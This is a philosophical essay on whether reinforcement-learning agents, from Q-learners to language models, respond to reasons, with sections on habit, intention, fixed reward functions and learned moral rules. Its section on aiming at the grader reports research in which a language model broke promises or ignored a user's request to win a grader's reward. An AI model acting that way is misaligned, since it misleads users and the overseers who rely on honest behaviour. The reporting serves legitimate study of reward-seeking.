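MuZero fits the argument best because it chooses its moves by searching with a model it has learned. But its hidden states need not describe the board, so it may represent little more about a move than that it leads to a good result. It would also keep pursuing an outcome that had lost its value. R-Max is a much weaker player, but it would respond to such a change because its rewards are in a separate table, and changing an entry there would change its next choice.

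Butlin's argument depends on how an agent chooses, so the Sokoban network could respond to reasons even though its training was model-free. When a planned route runs into a wall, the network erases part of the route and develops another. The wall is a fact that counts against the route, and experiments that altered the network's plans showed that these plans guide its moves. The network builds some routes backwards from the targets, unlike the usual forward search, but these routes still depend on where each push would take a box. The network therefore seems to respond to facts about whether a route will work. Nobody has shown that it responds to facts about whether a target is worth reaching, because its targets were all worth the same.

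Whether a language model counts as an agent depends on how it was trained. Butlin argued in 2022 that a model trained only to predict the next word is not an agent, because its outputs during training never affect its later inputs. Reinforcement learning can change this, since each word the model writes becomes part of its next input and the reward depends on the whole answer. A 2024 paper by Margaret Li and colleagues, cited in LawZero's *Goals Without Authors*, describes how such training makes a model less faithful to the full range of human text and more like a coherent agent pursuing a goal.

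According to the slides in *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, Butlin (2024) accepts that chatbots with this training are agents, even though they are trained on single prompts rather than whole conversations. He also accepts that many language agents, which combine a language model with a memory and software that lets it act repeatedly, are agents. Examples include the 25 characters in a simulated town, whose actions are chosen by querying a language model. When the model decides what a character who is planning a party should do next, it may pick an action because it would help the party, or because people in stories about parties tend to do it. Behaviour alone will seldom show which explanation is right, since sensible characters in stories also do what works. Butlin therefore treats whether the model has learned practical reasoning as an open empirical question.

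Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini are more confident, arguing that on most leading theories of mind, language agents plausibly have beliefs and desires. This is partly because the sentences these agents store about the world and their goals affect behaviour as beliefs and desires do. Perrier and Bennett (2025) argue in *Position* against treating such systems as normal agents with coherent goals, because they inherit language models' unpredictability and tendency to make things up. Unpredictability is a serious problem on Mantel's account, which requires a reliable competence, but it matters less if a single action can be a response to a reason.

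*Against Coercion* (2026) sets a lower standard, close to Fischer and Ravizza's weak reactivity, and suggests that current language models are arguably somewhat responsive to reasons. But the man who would leave his house only if it were on fire meets that standard too. The paper also notes that a language model can analyse a problem deeply in text without acting on its analysis.

A language model is therefore the most likely to meet Dung's requirement of reflection, but the link between its reasoning and its action is the least certain. MuZero's search controls its moves, but MuZero cannot assess whether a consideration is a good one. A language model can write that the food is now worthless and so gives the animal no reason to turn left. If the model turns right because it wrote this, and would revise the judgement on learning that the animal was hungry again, there is a stronger case that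 it acts for a reason in Dung's sense than that MuZero does. But what it wrote is not evidence that it acted for that reason if it would have turned right regardless.

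## Whether habits and model-free policies respond to reasons

Butlin's argument applies to agents that predict what their actions would lead to and evaluate the results. A Q-learner chooses without doing either, as people often do when they act from habit. Both still do what they have reason to do much of the time, but whether they do it because of those reasons depends partly on what a stored value contains.

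### What a stored value leaves out

In *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, Greene (2017) describes a rat that finds cheese after turning right out of a red room. If the rat is a model-free learner, the reward attaches a good feeling directly to the turn. The next time the rat is in the red room, it feels an urge to turn right but has no record that cheese lies ahead.

Suppose turning right is worthwhile because of the cheese. A rat that responds to this reason should lose interest in the turn when it loses interest in the cheese. A stored value cannot produce that change because it does not specify which outcome the reward came from, so the rat keeps turning right after the cheese is devalued. The objection also applies when the rat is hungry and turning right is a good choice. A rat acting on a stored value would still turn right if the cheese were worth nothing to it, so the cheese's current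 worth does not affect what it does.

In addition, facts affect a model-free learner's values only by changing the rewards it gets, whereas any fact that favours an action can be a normative reason. Greene imagines that a rat's favourite food contains a slow poison that the rat cannot detect. If the rat had a model and understood English, someone could warn it, and it could add the harm to its model. To learn to avoid the food, a model-free rat would have to eat something that soon made it ill.

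Greene accepts that intuitions can be intelligent, since they may draw on years of varied experience. But he distinguishes flexibility in forming an intuition from flexibility in using it. People who consider pushing a man off a footbridge to save five others from a runaway trolley can override their horror, but they cannot make it disappear. Greene compares intuitions to a camera's automatic settings. A smart camera could adjust these settings based on which photographs its owner keeps, but the owner still has to take the next picture with the current settings.

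A process can use a model and still be inflexible. Greene points out that people may understand sentences by using an unconscious model of their language. If the grammar changed overnight, sentences that followed the new rules would still sound wrong to them. The objection to stored values therefore applies to any process that a relevant fact cannot influence in time, including a search like MuZero's when it relies on outdated values.

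### The regress argument

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard holds something close to the view that only deliberation responds to reasons. On her account, a person acts for a reason only if they recognise a consideration as a reason and this recognition moves them. Korsgaard imagines a man who has been conditioned so that, whenever he wants a drink and believes a pencil sharpener is in front of him, he puts a coin in it. His desire and belief cause the action but do not make sense of it. She argues that conditioning him to do something sensible instead would not make him any more rational.

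However, conditioning could also produce the recognition of a reason. Suppose a woman wants more satisfying work, believes that a new job would provide it, and recognises that this gives her a reason to look for one. If a desire and a belief can simply occur in her and move her, so can the recognition. To rule this out, she would have to recognise a reason for that recognition, then a reason for the second recognition, and so on without end.

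Deliberation leads to the same problem, because deliberating is also something people do, usually for reasons. The woman might start thinking about a job offer because the decision matters, and stop because the deadline is near. If she could respond to a reason only after deliberating, she would first have to deliberate about whether to deliberate, and before that about whether to do that, so she could never start. Some responses to reasons must therefore come without prior deliberation, including those that start and guide deliberation.

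Kalis and Ometto (2019), in *An Anscombean Perspective on Habitual Action*, count Peter Railton, Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder among the philosophers who hold that acting for a reason does not require conscious deliberation. Railton (2017), in *Moral Learning*, finds a regress argument in David Hume's work. If applying each rule required another rule, no one would ever reach a conclusion. Hume's answer was that the mind spontaneously extends past patterns to new cases and weakens the expectations that fail.

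The regress argument shows that some undeliberated processes respond to reasons, but not which ones. They could all be unconscious forms of planning. Much of Railton's evidence concerns such planning. When a rat that has explored a maze approaches a choice of paths, activity in its mental map runs ahead along each path in turn. While the rat rests, the activity traces short cuts it has never taken. Railton (2014) similarly argues in *The affective dog and its rational tale* that intuitions are not automatic reactions, because the affective system learns flexibly. This work supports the idea that agents can respond to reasons without deliberating, but it does not show that they can do so by looking up a stored value.

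Kalis and Ometto raise a further problem for Railton. He says that the unconscious process must be "of the right kind", which is meant to exclude cases like that of the climber whose thought makes her lose her grip. But philosophers usually explain the right kind of process by appealing to conscious awareness or practical reasoning, which Railton says are absent from habitual action. Mantel's theory of competences may help him answer this, since it allows inclinations to follow the relevant facts without reflection. He would then have to show that habits include such a competence.

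### Two defences of habitual action

In *Habits in action*, Pollard (2002) agrees that many habitual actions are not done for reasons, but argues that they can still be rational. He thinks philosophers since Davidson have equated acting rationally with acting for reasons because they took deliberate action as their only model. He defines a habitual action as one that people repeat, perform without deliberating or trying, and keep under their control. They can override it for a good reason or on a whim, which they cannot do with a heartbeat or a knee reflex. A British driver who stays on the left after leaving the ferry in Calais can therefore be blamed, even though driving on the left is a habit.

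Pollard's defence does not preserve the claim that these actions respond to reasons, but they still differ from reflexes because the driver has other abilities that could have stopped the habit. A simple Q-learner has no comparable abilities. It sometimes passes over the action with the highest stored value, but it does so at random, not because anything is wrong with that action.

Owens (2017) argues in *Habitual agency* that habitual actions can be intentional and free even when the person sees nothing good in them. One of his examples is Chris, who arrives at a beach where almost everyone is naked. He thinks "I don't go naked in public" and keeps his trunks on, without considering whether this would spare him embarrassment. In another, an author asks Sarah what she thought of a chapter she disliked. She tells the truth out of habit, although it will hurt the author and do nobody any good.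 Neither Chris nor Sarah weighs the options or judges that they ought to act as they do.

Owens thinks their control lies in their attitude to the habit. Sarah would not act on the habit if she judged that truthfulness had no value. She need not think about this when she answers the author, and may never have done so. It is enough that she has not rejected the habit and would stop acting on it if she did.

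This distinguishes habits from standing resolutions, which Owens calls policies, though not in the reinforcement-learning sense. Someone who resolves to run every day to live longer should reconsider if they learn that running is likely to cause a seizure. A habit may have no single purpose that could lapse in this way. Someone might walk on Monday because the sun is shining, on Tuesday to get away from work and on Wednesday to escape a family row, and have a habit of walking by Friday. A stored value similarly combines rewards from different outcomes into one total. Greene regards the resulting insensitivity as a limitation, but Owens thinks that acting from such a habit can still make sense if the person values the habit for its own sake.

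His defence does not extend far beyond people. He excludes automatic routines, such as probing a gap in one's teeth with one's tongue, and requires that a habit grow out of choices in which the person saw some point. Being able to stop is not enough. Nail-biting is not intentional just because someone might give it up on learning that it disgusts others. A Q-learner does not choose actions because it sees a point in them, and it cannot judge whether a habit is worth having. Many habits in the technical sense fail the same conditions, perhaps including the distracted driver's turn towards an old address.

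### Can a model-free agent intend an outcome?

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that model-free agents can have intentions. Their concern is legal, since intent separates murder from accidental killing and is part of the definition of fraud. They argue that if nobody could attribute intent to an algorithm, some laws would be unenforceable when algorithms act.

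They use a definition by the legal philosopher R. A. Duff, under which a person acts with the intention of bringing about an outcome if:

- they want the outcome
- they believe that the action might bring it about
- they act because of that belief

The definition does not mention planning. Ashton and Franklin suggest that an agent wants an outcome if its reward function favours that outcome over others. If an action makes the outcome more likely during training, the agent becomes more likely to choose that action. When the agent later follows the resulting policy, one could say that it is acting on a belief that the action might bring about the outcome. They admit that this may be "stretching belief too far", since the agent has no model.

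The step from reward to belief is the weakest part of the argument. The animal learned to turn left at the junction because left led to food. This explains how its preference arose, but a belief that left leads to food should also affect what the animal does when its desires change. If the animal has this belief and knows it is full, it should not turn left for food. The stored value of 10 has no such effect. It records only a total, so the learner has not stored which outcome shaped the turn, though an observer who knows the reward function can tell.

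Duff also offers another test: an agent intends the effects without which it would, at the time of acting, regard the action as a failure. Ashton and Franklin suggest applying this to agents that store values, by looking for something like disappointment. The obvious measure is a negative reward prediction error. Suppose the stored value of turning left is still 10 in each of these cases:

| What the animal finds on the left | Reward | Prediction error |
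|---|---|---|
| Food, while it is hungry | 10 | 0 |
| Something else that it likes equally well | 10 | 0 |
| Food, after a large meal | 0 | −10 |

The animal is disappointed when it finds food it does not want, but not when it finds something equally good in place of food. So this test shows at most an intention to get reward, not an intention to get food. The test does not apply to a policy without stored values, because such a policy has no expectations that could turn out to be wrong.

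Ashton and Franklin accept that identifying a model-free agent's intentions takes outside analysis. They suggest that a recommender system built to maximise user engagement might intend to change its users' preferences, if this is a necessary means to that end. An outside analyst has to work out that it is necessary, because the system has no model it could use to do so. They conclude that model-free agents may count as intentional only when considered together with the environment in which they learned. This could be enough for a court that wants to know what an algorithm's behaviour aims at. But to respond to a reason, an agent must itself be sensitive to the fact that favours the action, and a history of reward does not guarantee this.

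### Responding over time

The better defence of model-free agents is based on what happens as they keep learning. Setman (2022) argues in *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks* that if every red room has cheese on the right, being in a red room is a reason for the rat to turn right. The rat detects that it is in a red room and does what that fact gives it reason to do. If the cheese moves or loses its worth, the stored value of turning right will also change, though slowly.

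After its large meal, with a learning rate of 0.5, the animal at the junction turns left twice and then, if it is still full, turns right. The food's worthlessness explains both why right is the better turn and why the animal now takes it. This is close to the single explanation that Heering requires, so there is a good case for counting the third turn, but not the first two, as a response to the reason.

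Now suppose the animal becomes hungry again just before the third trip. Food is worth 10, but the animal still turns right, because the stored value of left has fallen to 2.5, below the 4 for right. It then gets no new evidence about the food, so unless it sometimes chooses at random, it will keep turning right. It responds to how good the food was on its last few visits, which is a useful guide only if the food's worth changes slowly rather than with every meal.

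One might object that only the learning process responds to reasons, and that each action merely carries out the result. Greene's broad use of "learning" shows why this matters, since he counts an animal's innate fear of predators as the product of its ancestors' trial and error. If a response to reasons only had to be shaped by past outcomes, a newborn animal's fear would be a response to attacks that happened before it was born. It seems more accurate to say that natural selection shaped the fear and the animal inherited it. In the junction example, the animal's values changed after it found the worthless food itself, so there is a better case for attributing the response to the animal.

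Fischer and Ravizza's account gives a reason to treat the two cases differently, because it requires the mechanism behind an action to be the agent's own as well as responsive to reasons. Setman notes that a hidden brain implant, hypnosis or brainwashing can prevent a process from being the agent's own. The junction animal's learning rule seems to belong to it as much as its stored values do. It is less clear that an artificial agent's training belongs to the agent if developers ran that training on their own computers and then stopped it.

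Ashton and Franklin describe the usual case, in which the policy becomes static once learning ends. If the junction animal had stopped learning before its large meal, it would keep turning left for food it no longer wanted. Nothing in the deployed agent responds to the food's current value, although the training process responded to its value at the time. If a company retrained the policy every month, the policy would follow changes in the outcomes. But people would have to decide to retrain it, so the response would belong to the company at least as much as to the agent.

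Freezing the weights does not stop every agent from learning, because recurrent networks can still adapt through their activity and language models through their prompts. A fixed policy can also respond to facts in its current input. If Setman's rat stopped learning, it would still turn right only in red rooms, as reliably as before, but it could not respond to a change in what the colour indicated.

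### A lookup table, a deep network and an athlete

A lookup table responds only to situations for which it has an entry. A deep network uses the same weights in many situations, so it can extend what it has learned to new ones. Suppose a network has trained on thousands of mazes with food in different places, and in a new maze it turns towards whichever side the food is on. The food's location is a fact that favours one turn, and it affects which turn the network makes.

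This makes the network more responsive, but it may have learned to follow the wrong fact, like the CoinRun agent that kept running to the end of the level after researchers moved the coin. Generalising to new mazes also does not make the network sensitive to a drop in the food's worth. Greene argues that even sophisticated model-free learning has this limitation if it guides choices by attaching values directly to actions. The condition matters because the network that learned to plan in Sokoban did more than attach values to actions, although its training was model-free.

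Skilled athletes seem to show that fast, practised action can respond to reasons. Kalis and Ometto quote Railton's description of basketball players and jazz improvisers as "exercising agency in a pure form". A basketball player adjusts continuously to a changing game. By contrast, the Soviet soldiers in another of Kalis and Ometto's examples landed in Cuba on a secret mission and marched away in perfect formation, a habit that suited their base at home but could expose them in Cuba.

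Kalis and Ometto use Elizabeth Anscombe's account of intentional action to explain the difference. A person acting intentionally knows what she is doing and why, without observing herself. Someone who leans on a doorbell by accident cannot say why she is ringing it. Someone chopping onions knows she is doing it to make risotto, even if she never stopped to plan it. This knowledge is part of the action and lasts throughout it, so it does not require earlier deliberation.

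Athletes can have such knowledge and still misunderstand their own technique. Players who catch a ball that is speeding up as it falls may report that it is falling at a constant speed. Kalis and Ometto argue that this mistake about the physics does not show that the players invent their reasons, because they still know that they are moving to a certain spot to catch the ball.

| | Lookup table with fixed values | Deep network with a fixed policy | Skilled athlete |
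|---|---|---|---|
| In a new situation | Has no stored response | May extend what it learned, but may follow the wrong fact | Adjusts within the limits of her skill |
| If the outcome loses its worth | Carries on | Carries on, unless its input shows the change and it can use this | Can stop once she notices |
| Does it know what the action is for? | No | Generalising does not show this | Yes, even if she cannot explain her technique |
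| Can it reject the habit? | No | Generalising does not show this | Yes, and she can practise a different one |

The athlete's advantage comes from the connection between her practised movements and her knowledge of the game, not from acting habitually. Because of that connection, a whistle can make her give up a catch she would otherwise have completed. The comparison between her and a network would be closer if researchers could show that the network's fast responses were connected to similar knowledge.

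### Judging one choice or the whole system

Much of the disagreement comes from people accurately describing different mechanisms. The lookup that selected the animal's first left turn after its meal does not respond to the food's worth, because no change in that worth would have altered the choice. But a mechanism that includes the learning rule and runs over several trips does respond to it, after some mistakes.

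The same is true when a separate program checks an agent's choices. Ashton and Franklin describe a shield, which stands between a model-free agent and its environment and blocks actions that would break a safety rule, often by using a model of the environment. Engineers usually treat the shield as separate from the agent, but one could also regard it as a second cognitive system within the agent. The agent and shield together may respond to a danger that the policy alone would not.

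If we could widen the mechanism without limit, almost anything would count as responsive to reasons. A thermostat would respond to the price of gas if the mechanism included an owner who turned it down when prices rose. If we narrowed the mechanism too far, even a planner would not count, since no single addition in its search responds to a reason. We can set the limit according to what we want to find out. To learn whether the animal turned left because of what food was worth to it at that moment, we need to look at what produced that turn, which cannot include learning that happened afterwards. To learn whether the animal can correct its mistakes, we need to include that later learning.

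Judging responsibility may require looking at an agent over time rather than at a single act. Setman considers Mariem, a driver who fails to stop for pedestrians. If weakness of will explains her failure, we can ask why she has not overcome it, and continuing to ask why may eventually lead to something she is not responsible for. Building on work by Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit, Setman answers that praise and blame help create the ability to respond to reasons and are partly justified by this effect. Blame can make a driver more attentive next time, even if her failure to stop was automatic. It cannot have this effect on a policy that no longer learns, but it may lead the people responsible for the policy to retrain it.

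## Whether a fixed reward function rules out responding to reasons

Blame can change what a learning agent does, but a reinforcement learner changes only in relation to a reward function it did not choose. In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, a May 2026 talk at UMass Amherst, the philosopher Chandra Sripada argues that such an agent is therefore not morally responsible for what it does. If his premises are true, the agent may also be limited in which reasons it can respond to.

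### Sripada's argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A designer, or biology, specifies the agent's reward function in advance.
2. An agent that acts knowingly and competently can choose only what promotes the aims in its reward function.
3. The agent's learning cannot revise the reward function.
4. So an agent with a bad reward function is not morally responsible for its bad actions.

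To illustrate the second premise, Sripada imagines an agent that gets a reward of 10 for cheese and 0 for grapes. It might reach the grapes by accident, or because it is wrong about which path leads to the cheese. But if its values are accurate and it makes no mistakes, it will choose cheese every time. Likewise, an agent whose reward function favours harm cannot knowingly and competently choose to do good.

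The third premise rests on a general feature of machine learning. A learning algorithm adjusts some numbers to do better by a given standard, and without that standard no adjustment would count as an improvement. A Q-learner can use a prediction error to detect that turning left brings less reward than it predicted, but not that food deserves a lower reward, because it calculates the error from the reward.

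People clearly acquire new aims, and Sripada allows for this. Nobody is born caring about the Detroit Lions, an American football team. But a child who innately finds athletic displays and time with Dad and friends rewarding might become attached to the team, and then find its wins rewarding too. When Sripada applies the term "reward function" to people, he uses it as shorthand for the innate basis of such attachments. He says it is an open empirical question whether people are reinforcement learners in this sense.

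The conclusion rests on an intuition that we should not blame an agent for failing to do what it could not knowingly and competently do. Sripada thinks his argument has the advantage of not assuming determinism, as Peter van Inwagen's argument against responsibility does. He also does not assume, as Galen Strawson does, that people are responsible for an action only if they are responsible for the preferences behind it. But it is doubtful that he can do without Strawson's assumption. Someone so honest that she could never knowingly cheat a friend still seems to deserve praise for her honesty. If the agent with the bad reward function seems blameless, this may be because someone else gave it its aims, which is close to Strawson's point.

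### Five proposals and Sripada's replies

Sripada considers five ways to avoid the conclusion. The first is to point out that real agents face far larger problems than choosing between cheese and grapes, and may deliberate, plan and control their impulses. He replies that all this would still serve the same reward function.

A second proposal is to add randomness. If the agent took the recommended action only nine times in ten, it would sometimes go for the grapes. It would be less predictable, but it still would not be choosing the grapes knowingly and competently.

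Third, the agent could learn its reward function using a higher-order one, which rewards it for adopting some aims and not others. The higher-order function would then be fixed and would limit which aims the agent could knowingly and competently adopt.

The fourth proposal is to reward the agent for doing whatever morality requires and let it work out what that is. Suppose the agent begins with the principle that it may deceive others for its own benefit. It asks whether it could rationally will everyone to follow this principle, finds that it could not, and replaces it with a new one. Sripada replies that an agent with a fixed reward for doing whatever its selfish interests require could follow the same reasoning to the same new principle, but the principle would not motivate it.

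The last proposal is that experience might correct an agent's initial aims in the way that evidence corrects initial beliefs in Bayesian learning. Two people who start with different probabilities for a claim can end up agreeing, given enough evidence, provided that neither starts at 0 or 1. Sripada objects that a Bayesian's probabilities correspond to a reinforcement learner's values and policy, which change with learning, and not to its reward function. The reward function corresponds to the standard of accuracy, such as the squared difference between a forecast and what happens. If a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.8 and it rains, the error is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. The forecaster can revise the next forecast after seeing rain, but the rain is not evidence that squared error was the wrong standard.

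### Reward as evidence of value

A talk at the same meeting offers a way to revive the Bayesian comparison. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, De Font-Reaulx (2026) argues that for people and animals, reward signals are evidence about value, not what the mind tries to maximise. A pleasant taste is evidence that food is worth eating, just as the light reaching the eye is evidence of how far away an object is. On his account, the mind estimates a hidden quantity, which he calls basic value, and can use evidence other than reward to do so. Someone who wants a doughnut may want it less as soon as they read that it contains 600 calories, without having to eat a disappointing one first.

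On this view, an agent can discover that something it finds rewarding is not worth pursuing. It would also have no reason to press a button that produced reward signals directly, since it would know the signals were misleading evidence. The signals can also mislead in ordinary life. If healthy eating has basic value but the signal tracks sugar, an agent that simply learns from the signal will not arrive at the right values.

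This answers Sripada only in part. De Font-Reaulx holds that basic value never changes. He defines it by its role in motivation, without claiming that it is really good. His example is Kurt, whose mind aims at holiness even if nothing in the world is holy. Sripada could therefore apply the same argument to whatever makes holiness Kurt's target.

### Reasons about means and reasons about ends

Responding to a reason is different from being morally responsible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, calling people responsible roughly means crediting them with certain powers and seeing their behaviour as the exercise of those powers. A three-year-old who puts on a coat because it is cold responds to a reason, but may lack the powers that would make blame appropriate. Sripada's conclusion could therefore be true even of an agent that always responds to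 reasons. If an agent takes a new path because someone has moved the cheese, its inability to prefer grapes does not change why it took that path.

The location of the cheese is a reason about means. An agent with a fixed reward function can still respond to such reasons, so a fixed reward function is compatible with Butlin's argument that planners act on facts that serve their goals. Outcome devaluation also tests only for responses to reasons about means, because a large meal changes what food is worth to an animal without changing its reward function. *Acting for the Right Reasons* describes reinforcement learning as "implemented instrumental rationality", because the agent learns efficient means to ends that the reward function supplies.

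Philosophers have long disagreed about whether an agent misses any reasons by taking its ends as given, and facts about learning algorithms do not settle the question. David Hume argued in 1739 that reason cannot set our ultimate ends. It can show that a desire rests on a false belief or that our means will not work, but it cannot condemn a desire that involves no such mistake. If he was right, and reasons for action depend on what the agent ultimately wants, an agent with a fixed reward function has no further reasons about ends to miss. If instead everyone has a reason to help a drowning person, regardless of their own desires, an agent whose reward function ignores drowning cannot knowingly and competently act on that reason.

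Even if Hume was wrong, whether a reward function prevents an agent from responding to reasons about ends depends on the function's content, not on whether it is fixed. An agent with a fixed reward for doing what morality requires could give up deception because deception is wrong. Sripada replies that another agent might have been given a selfish target. This shows that the first agent was lucky, which may count against praising it, but not that it failed to respond to the reason. The harder problem is practical, since a designer would have to turn "whatever morality requires" into a rule that assigns numerical rewards.

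### Learned goals that differ from the reward

Sripada's second premise describes an agent with accurate values, but a trained network may have learned to pursue something that only coincided with reward in training, such as reaching the end of the level in CoinRun. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the general problem formally. If two goals lead to the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere, training may produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong one.

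Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied which goals agents acquire and how later training affects those goals. Their agents saw small mazes as images and moved through them to reach an object, such as a red cross. The reward was 1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for every other step. Brown and Young trained 12 agents on one object each, then trained copies of these on a second object, which produced another 96 agents. Each stage of training lasted three million steps. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first. Some of the objects had colours or shapes the agent had never seen.

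Nothing in training determined how an agent should choose between two unfamiliar objects, but the choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used each agent's choices in some of the pairs to score the objects, then used the scores to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were correct 89.7% of the time. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Agents trained in two stages still valued features of the object from the first stage, even when the object from the second stage did not share them.

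To explain these patterns, Brown and Young modelled an agent's preferences with ten numbers, compared with 4.8 million in the network. In a simplified version, each colour and shape has a value, and an object is worth the sum of its colour and shape values. Training raises the value of the goal object to a fixed level, say 4, by adding the same amount to both features. An agent that starts from zero and trains on red crosses ends up with 2 for red and 2 for cross. If it then trains on black crosses, these are already worth 2 because of their shape, so black and cross gain only 1 each.

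| Training | Red | Black | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Red cross, then black ring | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Black cross, then red cross | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

In the third row, a feature that appears in both stages gains value and limits how much the new feature gains. Brown and Young observed both effects. In the last row, the agent would prefer a black ring to a red one, even though it most recently earned its rewards from red crosses. The full model also allows some features to be easier to learn than others. When fitted only to agents trained in one stage, it predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order seems to matter less than the example suggests. Brown and Young used one type of network and one training method, and trained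 each agent only once.

Sripada could say that an agent pursuing a leftover goal is making a mistake, because its values do not match its reward function. But only someone who compares the two can see the mistake. Once training has stopped, nothing in the agent corrects it, and the agent pursues the old goal as skilfully as the new one. His second premise is therefore true of an ideal learner but can be false of a trained network. This does not mean that these agents can revise their ends for good reasons, since their preferences changed because the researchers rewarded something else, not because the agents found anything wrong with red crosses.

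### Aiming at the grader

In other cases, training does seem to produce an agent that aims at reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the choices of OpenAI's language model o3 depended on what it believed about the grader, the automatic process that scores its answers. The tests used versions of o3 from different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training.

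Researchers further trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents described company leaders who prefer honesty and a grader that rewards finishing the task. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

| Stage of o3's training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
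|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding tests, the later model was also more likely to adopt whatever programming style it thought the grader preferred, such as double quotation marks. Its choices between the preferences of other parties, such as users and developers, changed much less. The size of the trend varied between tests. The method does not show whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further modification.

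The later model usually kept its promise when it believed that the grader rewards honesty. The promise was a good reason to do so, but the other copy had made the same promise and usually broke it. Much of the honest behaviour therefore seems to depend on what the model thought the grader rewarded. This resembles the case of Finn, who turned off the film only to annoy Lisa.

### Goals given in words

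The maze agents' goals were in their weights, while a language model can receive a new goal in every prompt. Its training may have rewarded it for doing whatever users asked. The reward function would then be fixed without specifying a particular goal, like a reward for doing whatever morality requires.

A model given a goal in words can also respond to objections stated in words. Suppose a user asks a model to order a cake with nuts for a colleague, and the model then reads that the colleague is allergic to nuts. If the model stops and asks the user what to do because of the allergy, it has responded to a reason against its goal without any change to its reward function. One could reply that the user's real goal was to please the colleague, so the allergy is only a reason about means. To respond to more than reasons about means, the model would have to question a goal that serves no other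 goal of the user's.

A model may also pursue a goal other than the stated one. In a transcript that Højmark and colleagues chose as an illustration, a user asks for an odd number, but data attached to the request show that the grader rewards even ones. The model knowingly ignores the user's request. Other models did what users asked, but one of them explained that graders would reward this. Højmark and colleagues changed the models' beliefs through training rather than in the prompt, partly because models can recognise this kind of conflict as a test when the prompt states it.

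### Building in moral reasons

Designers can also represent moral reasons separately from reward, as *Acting for the Right Reasons* does with a module. The paper's example is a robot that delivers packages across a narrow bridge. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the robot pulls them out. The robot may also push someone in if it bumps into them on the bridge.

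The robot starts with no moral rules and learns them case by case. When it does something wrong, a moral judge, who could be a person or a program, states what it should have done and why. If it passes a drowning person, the judge says that it should have rescued them because they were drowning. The robot then adds a rule linking drowning to a duty to rescue. Suppose it also has a rule to wait when someone is on the bridge, and a person on the bridge blocks its way to a drowning person. With no ranking between the rules, it picks one at random. If it waits and the judge objects, it ranks rescue above waiting from then on.

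In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) built and tested a version of this agent. One network learned to deliver packages and another to rescue people. A third estimated the risk of pushing someone off the bridge, and a filter blocked actions that were too risky. The learned rules decided which of these controlled the robot. For comparison, Dargasz trained an agent with no rules, whose single reward function combined delivering, rescuing and not pushing. Each agent then played 1,000 episodes.

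| | Agent with learned rules | Agent with combined reward |
|---|---|---|
| Packages delivered | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Episodes in which someone fell in | 631 | 874 |
| Successful rescues | 631 | 874 |
| People pushed off the bridge | 44 | 0 |

The agent with rules pushed people only in the 44 episodes in which its two duties conflicted, as its ranking of those duties allowed. The other agent had learned that it had time to let the person on the bridge move on before going to the rescue. It had also learned where someone would fall in, and waited there. The agent with rules had often finished its delivery before anyone fell.

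Dargasz regards this as overfitting, because the second agent relied on peculiarities of its training environment. In a different test, an agent with combined reward had trained with a person blocking the left of two bridges. When a person blocked the right bridge instead, the agent delivered only 477 packages in 1,000 episodes and pushed people off 195 times. But how long a drowning person can survive is also morally relevant, and the agent with rules could not take it into account because its rules mention neither consequences nor probabilities.

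Reward still determined what the duties meant in practice. The judge wanted the robot to stay still while anyone was on the bridge, but the network had learned only to avoid pushing people, so the robot walked onto the bridge behind them. The judge corrected the robot for this, although the robot's rules were the ones the judge had taught it.

### Can a reward be a reason?

Metanormative theory studies the concepts philosophers use to assess actions, such as rightness, goodness and reasons, in morality and elsewhere. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, ask how the parts of a reinforcement learner correspond to these concepts. They suggest that an action or policy can be right or good by the standard a reward function sets, and that a positive reward might count as a reason for the action that earns it.

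They see two difficulties with treating rewards as reasons. There are usually several reasons for and against an action, but an ordinary reward function gives it one number. Reasons also differ in kind. Going for a run is uncomfortable and good for one's health, but a total reward of +3 records neither fact. Stored values also leave out this information, but here it is missing from the reward itself.

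Knoks and Slavkovik also examine an example by David Abel and colleagues, in which an agent does not know whether it is ethical to bake people a cake or to kill them. The agent earns a reward of 1 for baking if baking is ethical, and 3 for killing if killing is. It can ask a companion first. If both possibilities are equally likely, asking carries no penalty and the wrong action earns nothing, then the expected reward is 0.5 for always baking, 1.5 for always killing and (1 + 3)/2 = 2 for asking first. Abel and colleagues call asking first the sensible policy. Knoks and Slavkovik object that the agent asks because asking maximises expected reward, so its behaviour is moral only incidentally.

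They prefer a design by Manel Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues that gives each value its own reward function, because it leaves room for different kinds of reason. Its weakness is that it always ranks the values in the same order. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in other situations a promise can matter more than someone's welfare. Dargasz's agent has a similar problem, since it ranks rescue above not pushing no matter how likely the push is to kill someone.

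### Following rules that represent reasons

When Dargasz's agent turns back from its delivery because someone is drowning, its action depends on a fact that favours the rescue. If the judge taught it the rule because drowning is terrible for the victim, that harm also helps explain why the agent acts. The agent therefore arguably responds to the reason, at least in the modest sense in which a rat can.

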